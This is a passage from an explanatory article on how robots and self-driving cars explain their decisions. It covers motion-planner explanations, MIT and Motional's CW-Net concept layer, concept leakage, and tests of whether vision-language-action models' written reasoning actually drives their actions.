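These methods need someone to provide the vocabulary first. For two of the Sokoban games, Sreedharan and colleagues collected 63 concepts from 13 students and wrote scripts to produce examples of them for the classifiers. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest spreading the work by sharing concepts between systems, and point out that existing programs already recognise many everyday objects. They still expect most vocabularies to have gaps. A system that outperforms people may also rely on ideas for which people have no words, and it would have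 to teach them those ideas before using them in an explanation.

Sridharan's robot learned missing rules, but in these tests it expressed them in terms it already had, such as size, surface and position. It could not have learned a rule that depended on how slippery an object was.

Detailed symbolic models also quickly become too large to search. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), from the same research group, describes a simulated household with about 10²⁵ possible states for just one agent and one person. To handle this, the group has the robot reason at two levels. It first plans with rooms and whole objects, then works out each step using only the relevant parts of a finer model that includes grid cells and cup handles.

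The robot can also explain its actions at either level. It can report that it went to the kitchen and picked up a cup, or that it went to a particular cell in the kitchen and took the large cup by its handle. Sridharan and Meadows treat the choice of level as separate from how many considerations the robot mentions and how fully it describes each step.

In *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, Sridharan argues that such layered designs should be the foundation for robots, with neural networks as one tool among many. Marfil and colleagues likewise think that deep learning alone can't reveal the reasons behind a robot's behaviour. They want robots to share explanations with people, who can confirm them before the robot adds them to its knowledge. That check matters because logic can't guarantee that a symbol means what its name suggests.

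### Valid in the model, false of the world

Suppose a car uses a neural network to detect red lights and pedestrians, and a logical rule that tells it to stop for either. Training rewards only the correct decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that a network which mistakes pedestrians for red lights would still stop every time it should. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. More training data doesn't help, even if it covers every combination of lights and pedestrians, because the faulty network makes the same decisions as a correct one. But its explanations can be wrong. If a pedestrian crosses when the light is green, the car will stop and explain that the light was red.

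Shortcuts arise when a rule treats two concepts alike, so that swapping them doesn't change the rule's result. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a network reads 1 as 2 and 2 as 1 but still satisfies every logical constraint. With a little direct evidence about the concepts, the network can learn which is which. For tasks with handwritten digits, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes giving the network one labelled image of each digit.

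Sridharan's robot recognises objects separately from planning, so ordinary recognition errors are a more likely problem for it. Mota and Sridharan's version enters the most probable colour, shape and size of each object into the logic program as certainties. The robot's explanation is therefore worded with the same certainty however clearly it saw the object.

Errors can also arise between the plan and the movement. The logic program decides that the robot should put a cup on the table, and a lower-level program moves the arm. If the sensors then indicate that the action very probably succeeded, the robot records its success as a fact. If the cup has actually slipped to the floor, the robot will give a false explanation of its next steps, because its reasoning, though valid, assumes that the cup is on the table.

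Questions about beliefs are useful in these cases. If the hospital robot turns back because it believes the corridor is closed, the nurse can ask why it believes this and learn that it saw a stand by the door. She can then look for the stand, and if she finds only a patch of yellow light, the fault is in the robot's vision, not its rules.

The logic can explain only some of the robot's actions. For example, it can explain why the Baxter picked up the blue block before the orange one, but not why its arm swung round one side of the tennis ball instead of the other, because the logic program didn't determine the arm's path.

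## A motion planner asked why it did not take another path

The path of a robot's arm usually comes from a motion planner, a program that works out how a robot can move from one position to another without hitting anything. Most motion planners return either a path or a failure notice. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, presents two prototypes that can also answer "Why did you fail?" and "Why path A rather than B?"

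### A path made of numbers

A configuration describes the robot's whole pose, including where its base stands and the angle of each joint. A trajectory ξ gives a configuration ξ(t) for every moment t. The planner looks for the trajectory that solves

min C[ξ] subject to Hᵢ[ξ] ≤ 0 for every i.

C is a cost, such as energy use. Each Hᵢ is a constraint, such as avoiding collisions or ending with the hand on a door handle. In one of Brandão and colleagues' simulations, the cost was the sum of the squared movements between successive waypoints:

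C[ξ] = Σₜ ‖ξ(t+1) − ξ(t)‖².

If a robot covers a route of length L in n equal steps without moving its joints, this comes to n(L/n)² = L²/n. With ten steps, the result is 3.6 for a 6-metre route and 6.4 for an 8-metre route.

Trajectories are hard to explain symbolically because nothing in them corresponds to a named action or rule. A task planner's answer can include the card that the robot has to collect, but a motion planner's output is a list of positions and angles, with no terms like "left of the table". A trajectory also has endless alternatives, because moving any waypoint by a millimetre produces another path.

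Some answers depend on how the planner searches. A sampling-based planner tries random configurations and links the usable ones into a tree until a branch reaches the goal. It can take a long time to find a way through a narrow gap. An optimisation-based planner starts from a rough guess, often a straight line, and keeps adjusting it. This is usually faster, but the planner may settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall.

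### Six kinds of answer

Brandão and colleagues distinguish six kinds of explanation.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Cost | A costs less than B |
| Constraint | B would hit the table |
| Algorithm parameter | the planner would have found B with five more seconds |
| Robot design | the arm is too short for B |
| Environment | B would work if somebody moved the chair |
| Clarification | B is impossible, but the similar path C is possible and costs more than A |

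Several of these can be true at once. If a robot can't reach a shelf, a longer arm or a closer shelf would solve the problem. An engineer can change the arm, while a person in the room can only move the shelf.

### "Why path A rather than B?"

With the optimisation-based prototype, the user enters the foil, ξ_B, as a series of waypoints. If it breaks a constraint, the program searches for a similar path that doesn't:

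ξ_C = argmin C[ξ] + α Σₜ ‖ξ(t) − ξ_B(t)‖² subject to H.

The second term penalises distance from the user's path, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the user's path was already possible, ξ_C equals ξ_B. The program then compares the costs of A and C. If A has the lower cost, the program gives that as the reason. Otherwise, the planner missed a path at least as good as A, and the program reports that the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to C.

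Suppose the robot took a 6-metre route round a table and the user drew a 5-metre line straight through it. The program might bend the line into an 8-metre route round the other side. It would then report that the user's path is impossible and that the closest alternative has a cost of 6.4, compared with 3.6 for the robot's route.

The program can work this out without symbols, because the cost function that ranked the planner's own paths can score any other path too. But its answer applies only to the path it scored. C balances low cost against closeness to the user's drawing, so a clumsy drawing can give C an unnecessarily high cost. If a tidier route round the same side were 5.5 metres long, its cost would be only 3.0, lower than that of the robot's choice. It would still be true that A has a lower cost than C, but saying so would mislead someone who wanted to know why the robot hadn't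 gone round that side. To answer that question, the program would have to remove the penalty for straying from the drawing and keep improving C.

Brandão and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Toyota robot reaching for a handle. They acted as a user who expected the robot to approach from the front, and deliberately drew a path that hit an object behind the robot. The program found a similar path without the collision and reported that the robot's original path scored better on the planner's objective.

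### Explaining a failure by running the planner again

When the planner finds no path, the program can look for constraints to relax. It solves the problem again for every combination of kept and dropped constraints, so three constraints give 2³ = 8 versions. It then selects a version that avoids collisions, keeps the cost low, drops few constraints and stays close to the original target. When the simulated robot couldn't grasp a water tap, the program answered that the robot would succeed if the speed limit were removed and the target were 0.15 metres from its original position. The researchers chose the weights for these four criteria, and different weights could have produced a different explanation.

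In another failure, the robot had to move its arm from above a table to below it, and the planner couldn't turn its straight-line starting guess into a usable path. The program tried random guesses until one worked, then reported that the original guess had caused the failure. The program changed only the guess and the planner succeeded, so this explanation has passed an intervention test on the planner itself.

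The sampling-based prototype does something similar with time. The planner had ten seconds to find a path to a shelf, and the simulated user asked why the robot didn't go round the left of a table. The program ran the planner again with a longer limit and stopped it when its current path was close enough to the user's:

‖ξ − ξ_B‖ ≤ d_min.

This happened after about 30 seconds, so the program gave the ten-second limit as the reason. That reason describes the planner's search, whereas a cost comparison is only a justification in Miller's sense. But the search is random, so a single rerun can't show whether the extra time or luck made the difference. Repeating the search several times with each limit would show which it was.

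### What 29 roboticists thought

Brandão and colleagues showed four of these explanations to 29 people with more than a year's experience of motion planning. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median satisfaction was 6 for each explanation. Participants also rated how well the planners they already used explained failures, and the median was 4. These ratings are only loosely comparable, because two of the four explanations were not about failures, and participants were rating prepared examples against their general experience. The researchers did not test whether the explanations helped participants find a fault.

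*How experts explain motion planner output* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) describes the criticisms, apparently from the same group, in more detail. Three people objected to the answer about the time limit, and one wrote that "runtime is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem". They wanted to know why the path was hard to find, for instance because of a narrow passage. Others asked why the constraints on the tap conflicted, or what made one path cost more than the other. Several thought the planner should have tried other starting guesses instead of explaining its failure.

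When the researchers asked what explanations would be useful, many suggestions were about the scene, such as an object being too far away or the surroundings being "cluttered". Seven of the 29 participants wanted to know what to change to get their desired result. A program can score a path without any concept of clutter, but it needs that concept to explain its decision in terms of clutter.

### Changing the map until the other path wins

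A cost comparison also did poorly in a study of path planning, where the planner decides only the robot's route. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni used a map of a campus divided into polygons, each labelled as easy or hard terrain. Hard terrain, such as stairs, had eight times the cost per metre of easy terrain. If someone asks why the robot didn't take path B, the program finds the fewest labels that would have to change for B to become the lowest-cost path.

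For example, suppose A is 40 metres of flat ground and B is 20 metres long, half of it stairs. A costs 40 and B costs 10 + 8 × 10 = 90. If the stairs were easy, B would cost 20, so the planner chose A because of the stairs. Relabelling just over seven metres of them as easy would be enough to bring B's cost below A's, so the smallest change may cover only part of a staircase.

The program first changes the map just enough to make B better than the robot's path. If a third path is now the best, the program requires B to be better than that one too, and repeats this until no path is better than B. The program took half a second to find an explanation with 14 changed polygons. A version of Chakraborti and colleagues' model reconciliation search, which the researchers had adapted to run faster on maps, took 49 minutes.

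Nineteen people with experience of planning algorithms took part in a test of the explanations. They guessed which of two paths was faster, then saw the answer and an explanation, and repeated this six times for each of two kinds of explanation. One kind gave only the two travel times, and the other showed the changes to the map.

| Explanation | People | Median share of correct guesses | Median confidence that they could change the result (1–7) |
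|---|---|---|---|
| Travel times only | 13 | 0.65 | 3 |
| One smallest set of changes | 13 | 0.8 | 6 |
| All equally small sets of changes | 12 | 0.65 | 5.5 |

The difference in guesses is about one extra correct answer in six, which is only weak evidence that the map changes improved understanding. The result still fits what the roboticists had asked for. People can apply the fact that stairs are slow to the whole map, but knowing that one path takes 30 seconds and another 35 helps them little with the next pair of paths. Seeing every possible explanation, up to 27, may have overwhelmed people.

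*Why did my robot choose this path* applies the same approach to off-road robots, with explanations based on slopes and obstacles.

### Guessing which path the person had in mind

Drawing a path is slow, and drawing one for a robot arm is especially difficult. Korpan and Epstein, in *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans*, avoid the problem by guessing the person's objective. Their program, WHY-Plan, answers "Why does your plan go this way?" In their example, the robot's objective is to avoid crowds, and the program assumes the person would take the shortest path.

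Let R be the robot's objective and H the one the program attributes to the person. The program finds the best path for each, P_R and P_H, and scores both paths by both objectives:

D_H = H(P_R) − H(P_H) ≥ 0

D_R = R(P_R) − R(P_H) ≤ 0

D_H measures how much the person loses by the robot's choice, and D_R measures how much the robot gains. In the example, D_H was 9.6 and D_R was −6,729. The program turns these numbers into phrases using ranges that a person has set. The robot says that there may be a "somewhat shorter" way but that its own is "a lot less crowded".

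This answer is fuller than "my path costs less" because it states the objective and the plan's disadvantage. It is also faithful to the objective that produced the plan. But if the person was thinking of a scenic route, or didn't know that a door was locked, the program has contrasted the plan with the wrong foil. Korpan and Epstein tested the program's speed on a simulated robot travelling to 40 destinations in an office, and it took an average of 4.9 milliseconds per explanation. They had not yet tested the explanations on people.

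Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, take the foil from the planner's own candidates. Their planner steers a ship away from collisions by comparing possible manoeuvres, and each one's cost is the sum of seven parts, such as collision risk and compliance with the rules of navigation. To explain its choice τ* over an alternative τ′, the program picks the part f with the largest value of

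f(τ′) − f(τ*).

It then reports a quantity a sailor can use, such as how close the ship would come to another vessel. The planner did compare these options, but the explanation leaves out any part of the cost on which the alternative was better.

Four experienced officers generally found the comparisons useful but reported more mental work. One ignored the explanations in a simple encounter because the planned path was clear enough. Three wanted to choose the alternative themselves. In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three officers rejected the planner's manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other vessels and use a manoeuvre that broke a navigation rule. None of the seven costs covered an agreement between ships, so the planner couldn't have evaluated that alternative properly.

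### Naming the obstacle

*Explainable Robot Navigation*, by Amar Halilovic of Ulm University (2025), describes early work that used LIME-style models to estimate how much each obstacle affected the robot and showed the result as a picture. Later versions added text and information about what people can do with an object, such as open a door or move a chair. In most situations, people preferred pictures and text together.

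*Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic, 2026) combines this vocabulary with replanning. For every nearby object, the program simulates one permitted change, such as opening a closed cabinet, and recalculates the cost of the best path. A change that reduces the cost from C₀ to C₁ scores C₀ − C₁, one that opens a route where there was none scores a fixed bonus, and any other change scores zero. If a chair and a cabinet stand in front of a library robot and only opening the cabinet would help, the robot asks someone to open it.

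They tested the program in 1,000 simulated grid worlds. In the 18.9% where at least one change was a correct answer, an average of 77.5% of the program's top two suggestions were correct, compared with 60.6% for a method that picked objects near the direct route. The simulated robot knew exactly where everything was, which a real one wouldn't. The program also considers only one change at a time. If two chairs block the only route, moving just one leaves it blocked, so both score zero and the robot can't explain what is in its way.

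A robot can name an obstacle correctly and still give the wrong reason for its path. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog that gives a language model a list of detected objects and the planned path. The model might produce "Chair on left, moving right", which suggests that the robot is turning because of the chair. But the robot doesn't give the model the planner's costs or the path it would take without the chair. If the route turned right there anyway, the robot would make the same turn even if the chair were removed.

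## A self-driving car that plans through named concepts

Designers can keep a robot from citing a reason that had no effect, as the guide dog might, by making its planner choose a path using the same named reasons that people later read. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a self-driving car company, built such a planner, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), and tested it in a real car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described an early version, and *Nature* published the final paper in September 2026.

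### Replacing the planner's last layer

A common kind of driving planner compares many possible trajectories, gives each a score and follows the best one. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a recent planner of this kind, selects

τ* = argmax s(τ, o),

where o is the sensor data and τ is a trajectory, a list of the positions the car would reach at regular intervals. The ship planner's costs had seven parts with names, such as collision risk. When a neural network calculates s, the result is a single number with no named parts.

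CW-Net starts with a planner that engineers have already trained. For each candidate trajectory τᵢ, the planner's network condenses the scene and the trajectory into a list of numbers, zᵢ, which its last layer turns into a score. The researchers replace that last layer with two steps:

cᵢ = g(zᵢ)

sᵢ = h(cᵢ)

The first step, g, estimates how strongly each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", applies. The second step, h, calculates the score from those estimates alone. Therefore, zᵢ can affect the choice of trajectory only through the concepts.

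The network that produces zᵢ is frozen, so training changes only g and h. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers taught CW-Net the concepts with 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and designed it to mimic the decisions of existing planners.

CW-Net's design follows that of a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts human-readable concepts and then bases its answer on them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of identifying a bird's species from concepts such as "black wings". Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, had already used a concept layer to predict driving commands and explain them. CW-Net adds a concept layer to a planner that already works, and its developers tried it on the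 road.

The extra layer did little harm to the driving. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference of less than 1% in a comparison with leading driving algorithms. But the old last layer and h could choose the same trajectory in nearly every scene while relying on different parts of zᵢ. So CW-Net's concepts explain the planner that contains them, but are weaker evidence about the original planner that CW-Net imitates.

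### A stop near parked cars and a stop at a cone

Kenny and colleagues tested the explanations with a safety driver, who sat behind the wheel ready to take over. They used an earlier experimental version of the planner that, according to Tomov, had notable gaps. The gaps made it useful for the tests, because there is little to explain when a planner never surprises its driver.

In the first test, where the car stopped near parked cars, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of the architecture, so the argument for faithfulness doesn't automatically apply. That argument depends on h having no input except the concepts. If a variant lets other information affect the score, or calculates the concepts alongside the decision, a concept can be active while something else stops the car. The variant's explanation would then need separate support, for example from changing the concept's value and checking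 whether the car still stops.

In the second test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. CW-Net's display instead showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data.

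Removing the cone was an intervention test of the driver's explanation, and the explanation failed. The result is weaker support for CW-Net's explanation, because many other possible causes, such as a marking on the road or an error in the map, would also have remained after the cone was gone. It also doesn't prove that the cone had no effect, because the imaginary vehicle may have been enough by itself to stop the car. A more direct test would be to lower the value of "approaching stopped vehicle" inside the network, with and without the cone on the road, and see which trajectory the planner chose.

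The display was useful even before anyone had done such a test. It gave the driver a second possible cause and, contrary to his own prediction, implied that the car would stop there even without the cone.

### The cyclist whom the planner ignored

In the third test, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the driver then noticed that the value for "close to cyclist" was low, and became more cautious around the cyclist.

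Later analysis supported that caution. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't configured to use information about cyclists. The planner chose trajectories that would have caused a collision. A separate, rule-based braking system overrode it and stopped the car when it got too close to the cyclist.

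This is the strongest of the three demonstrations. Someone watching only the car's movements would have seen it stop every time and might have come to trust the planner. With the display, the driver could suspect a fault that did not show in the car's behaviour, and slow down or take over sooner.

The driver could interpret the low value correctly only because he could see the cyclist. An empty road would likely produce the same value. If a cyclist were hidden behind a van, the driver couldn't tell from a low value whether the planner had checked for cyclists and found none or had no information about them.

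The test also contradicts a broad claim about CW-Net. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and the car can report which one. But in the cyclist case, the backup system caused the braking, and the concepts had led the planner to keep going.

Motional and MIT call the explanations "causally faithful". In the main design, this reasonably describes the step from the concepts to the planner's choice, because h can use only the concepts. The description doesn't cover the parts of the car that can override that choice. A driver's display would need at least one more signal, showing whether the planner or the backup system controls the brakes.

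CW-Net can show that "approaching stopped vehicle" had a high value, but it also can't explain why. Sridharan's table-top robot could trace some of its beliefs back through rules to facts such as an object's size, whereas CW-Net's concepts come out of an ordinary neural network. Tomov's suggestion that the planner's training caused the imaginary vehicle is plausible, but nothing on the display supports it. A heat map over the input might show where to look, though it would have the usual weaknesses of such maps.

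### When the concepts are wrong

According to MIT News, the large set of labelled scenes enables CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But The Rundown reports that CW-Net misclassifies some concepts, citing the supplement to the *Nature* paper, so the concept on the display may not match what is on the road.

An explanation can be faithful even when the concept it cites is inaccurate. If the network wrongly detects a stopped vehicle and the car stops for that reason, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explains the decision, although there is no such vehicle on the road. Engineers need to know about such mistakes, but the same display could mislead a passenger who treats it as a description of the traffic.

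A harder problem is whether the number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" actually represents a stopped vehicle. CW-Net drives almost as well as leading planners even though it gets some concepts wrong. Some of these errors may not matter. For example, if a false alarm raises a concept's value equally for every candidate trajectory, the ranking may stay the same. Alternatively, the numbers may carry useful information unrelated to their labels.

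### When a concept carries other information

Researchers call this concept leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which a network learns the concepts "4" and "5", and a later layer uses them to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The images contain no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts is always "no". The concepts should therefore be useless for the task, but the network's estimates of them still help.

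This is possible because the estimates can take values between yes and no. Suppose the network gives a 6 a 2% chance of being a 4 and gives a 7 a 1% chance. Both estimates are correctly close to zero, but the next layer can use the difference between them to distinguish even from odd. In the same way, small changes in "close to cyclist" could give h information about the curve of the road or the distance to the kerb. The explanation would be causally faithful in one sense, because the planner's choice would depend on that estimate, but the label would mislead people about the reason.

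The usual training method doesn't prevent this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that it requires each part of the concept layer to predict its concept, without requiring it to exclude everything else. If Z is the network's internal value for a concept, C the true concept and X the input, training tries to increase

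I(Z; C),

the amount of information that Z gives about C. It puts no limit on

I(Z; X | C),

which is what Z reveals about the input beyond the concept itself. In the worst case, Z could encode the whole input. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the second quantity.

Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 removes the small differences, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take. Adding more concepts can make it worse. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that even random concepts unrelated to the task can keep accuracy high when there are nearly as many concepts as values in the network's internal representation.

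One possible test for CW-Net comes from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which measures leakage as

Λ = max(ACC_f − ACC_optimal, 0).

ACC_f is the model's accuracy with its own estimates of the concepts, and ACC_optimal is the best accuracy any model could achieve with the true concepts. Suppose the true labels allowed at most 80% accuracy in ranking trajectories and CW-Net reached 90%. The extra 10 percentage points would have to come from information that the true labels don't contain. A result of zero wouldn't rule out leakage, since the network might use its concepts poorly and compensate with other information.

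Some leakage seems likely. Two trajectories that pass a cyclist at 1.4 and 1.6 metres may both count as "close to cyclist", but a good planner has to choose between them. Driving also depends on details that no short list of concepts can cover. If CW-Net drives almost as well as planners without a concept layer, its concept estimates probably carry some of those details. Some of this leakage may be harmless, such as when a higher value for "close to cyclist" simply means that the cyclist is closer. But the small loss in performance isn't evidence that the labels describe everything the planner uses.

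### Is leakage always bad?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage isn't always harmful. A model with an incomplete set of concepts must either lose accuracy or get the missing information some other way. An animal classifier with no concept for scales, for example, will have trouble recognising reptiles. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. Correcting the concepts is a practical way to test whether the model uses them as an expert would.

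Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can make the final answer worse by any amount, even when a model almost meets the two conditions that are supposed to make leakage benign. The first condition is that the model keeps all the useful information its named concepts lack. The second is that the information about each concept stays in the part of the network that a correction changes. The result holds even when the model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first.

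They measure the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the model's average error after the correction and R_∅ is its error beforehand. A positive result means that the correction did harm. The risk is especially relevant when a person corrects only some of the concepts, as a busy user probably would.

An invented example shows how a partial correction can go wrong. A car stops if its values for "stopped vehicle ahead" and "pedestrian ahead" add up to at least 1. A stopped vehicle is ahead and there is no pedestrian, but the network has confused the two.

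| Correction | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Sum | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | stops |
| Pedestrian only | 0 | 0 | 0 | drives on |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | stops |

The car was right to stop but did so for the wrong reason, and accurately correcting the concept makes it drive into the vehicle. Training a model to perform well after a person corrects every concept doesn't reliably prevent such failures. Verghese and colleagues reduced them substantially by also penalising the model whenever a single correction increased its error.

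This matters for explanations as well as corrections. "Would the car have driven on if it hadn't registered a stopped vehicle?" is a counterfactual question, and the obvious way to answer it with CW-Net is to set that concept to zero and recalculate the scores. The result would correctly predict what h does with the new number, but if the number also encodes the shape of the road, the test changes two things at once, like the fat-hand interventions in Breakout. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) presents measures of leakage that strongly predict how models behave under such changes, so engineers could check for this problem before relying on the answers.

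### Whether people understood the car better

The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people predict what the car would do. The Rundown describes an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and a separate study that analysed 99 people after attention checks. The second study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is better than comparing them with no information, because both groups had something extra to look at. The researchers reported that explanations improved predictions, including those about surprising events.

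In the recordings for the 99-person study, a person was driving the car on public roads in Las Vegas, so the concepts on the display didn't cause the car's movements. The study is good evidence that named concepts help people follow a driving scene. It is weaker evidence that people benefit from learning a planner's real reasons, since an accurate description of the traffic might have helped them just as much.

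Nobody has shown that the explanations reduce crashes. According to The Rundown, the project's website describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner. It also says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. A safety driver who reads "close to cyclist: 12%" has to notice that the number is too low and work out what that implies while still watching the road. This is much less of a problem for an engineer reviewing a recording afterwards.

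### "Why did you stop rather than drive on?"

CW-Net's display shows concepts beside the trajectory the planner has chosen. This answers a plain "why?", but the driver must work out how the concepts would have differed for another trajectory. The network has the information needed to show that comparison. If h scores every trajectory in the same way, using only the concepts, two trajectories can get different scores only if their concept values differ.

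Suppose h multiplies each concept by a fixed weight and adds the results. The numbers in this example and the concept "keeping up with traffic" are invented.

| Concept | Weight | Value if the car stops | Value if it drives on | Effect on the lead of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +3.2 |
| Close to cyclist | −6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keeping up with traffic | +2 | 0 | 1 | −2.0 |

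Stopping scores −1.0 and driving on scores −2.2, so the car stops. A contrastive answer would be that driving on would have brought the car towards a stopped vehicle, which outweighed the delay. "Close to cyclist" has the largest weight but doesn't affect the choice, because its value is the same for both trajectories. If h were a more complicated function, the contributions would be harder to separate, though a program could still change one concept at a time and recalculate both scores.

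*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) comes closer to giving answers of this kind. It links the scores of individual candidate trajectories to concepts that its method finds inside the planner's network, without training the network on a list of labels. These concepts could also be used to change how the planner drives without retraining it, which is some evidence that they affect its decisions.

In the cyclist test, even a complete comparison of scores would have given the wrong answer to a driver who asked why the car stopped rather than driving on, because the planner had chosen to drive on. A program that looked only at the planner would have found no reasons for stopping, and might have presented the planner's reasons for driving on as if they explained the stop. To answer correctly, it would first have to check which system had stopped the car.

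## Robot policies that state reasons in words, and what their internal features show

CW-Net can give only reasons drawn from its designers' list of concepts. A vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into robot movements, can have a much larger vocabulary. Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots. Since the network can produce sentences, some developers train it to write out its reasoning before the robot moves.

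Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give the example of a self-driving car whose lane is blocked by a fallen tree. The car's vision-language-action model might write that it should change lanes because the next lane is clear and the dashed centre line allows it to cross. This would give a passenger most of the answer to why the car changed lanes rather than stopping, but the model might have steered the same way whatever it had written.

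### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects how the policy actually selects its action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. Training a network to describe the road may teach it to detect things that matter for steering, even if the descriptions have no effect once it is driving. If a car's written reasoning leads it to steer into the wrong lane, that reasoning faithfully explains the decision even though the decision was bad.

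Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the written reasons. Removing the tree instead would not show whether the text influences the steering. The car should stay in its lane if the written reasons are faithful, but it could also do so if the text has no influence, because the camera image feeds both the text and the steering.

Their policy writes three things before it plans a trajectory a: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃), such as keeping to the lane or turning right. In a perfectly faithful policy, each step would depend only on the one before it, starting from the observation o:

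p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃).

To test this, an experimenter overwrites one of the three parts, lets the policy continue from there, and looks at the trajectory. If the experimenter overwrites the manoeuvre, the result should be

p(a | do(z₃ = "turn right"), o) = p(a | "turn right").

The car must now turn right, even if it had written "lane keeping" based on its view of the road. If it stays in its lane, information from the camera is reaching the steering without passing through the words.

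Taken literally, this definition is too strict for a car that has to drive well. The words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is or how sharply the road bends, so the planner still needs the camera image to plan the turn. A more practical definition would require the words to determine which manoeuvre the car makes, while allowing the image to determine its exact path.

### Better driving without better reasons

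Foutter and colleagues first studied Alpamayo, an openly available family of driving VLAs. They compared two checkpoints, versions of a network saved at different stages of training. The earlier one had learned to imitate annotated examples of driving. The later one had also gone through reinforcement learning, in which a network tries responses and receives rewards for good ones.

An annotator read both checkpoints' reasoning for 200 driving scenes and judged whether the two texts differed substantially and whether each matched the scene. The researchers then checked which checkpoint's planned trajectory was closer to an expert driver's, measuring errors along the road and to the side separately.

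The later checkpoint most reliably had lower sideways error than the earlier one when its reasoning was also better. But it also tended to steer better when neither checkpoint's text matched the scene, and when only the earlier one's did. When the two texts were alike, its error along the road fell by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning matched the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between better reasoning and better driving weak and inconclusive.

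That reading is fair because dividing 200 scenes into several groups leaves few in each. The comparison also doesn't test faithfulness directly, because a description of the road may be accurate without influencing the steering, or may determine the steering despite being inaccurate, as when CW-Net registered a stopped vehicle on an empty road.

### Why consistent text is not enough

Overwriting text during training would be impractical, according to Foutter and colleagues, so they looked for something easier to measure. They check five pairs for consistency: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the trajectory, and the justification and the trajectory. The last pair catches a policy whose trajectory fits the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. Each pair scores R = 1 if it is consistent and 0 if not, and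 the score for the whole response is the product

F = R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅.

A single contradiction reduces F to zero, so faithfulness requires consistency. If a policy writes that it will slow down and then speeds up, its words did not determine its speed in the way the definition requires.

A robot policy's stated reasons can match its movements without causing them, because the policy can produce the two by separate routes. Suppose a driving network has learned to brake whenever it detects brake lights ahead, and has separately learned to write "the car in front is slowing, so I should brake" for the same images. The text and the movement match, but if someone changed "brake" in the text to "speed up", the car would still brake. The text would then be a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the movement.

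### Training a policy to match its words

Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to estimate the probability c that a pair is consistent. Its training examples included reasoning from expert demonstrations, a policy's own output, and texts with inserted contradictions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the pairs. On a sample of 100 responses, its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent pairs, was 0.87.

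They then used the critic in reinforcement learning. Apart from a term for using the right format, the reward was

−(trajectory error) + Σ log c, summed over the five pairs.

The logarithm heavily penalizes a clear contradiction. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one falls to 0.1, the sum drops to −2.72.

The researchers trained several policies from the same starting point on driving scenes from the United States, then tested them on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. Trajectory error is the average distance from the expert's path.

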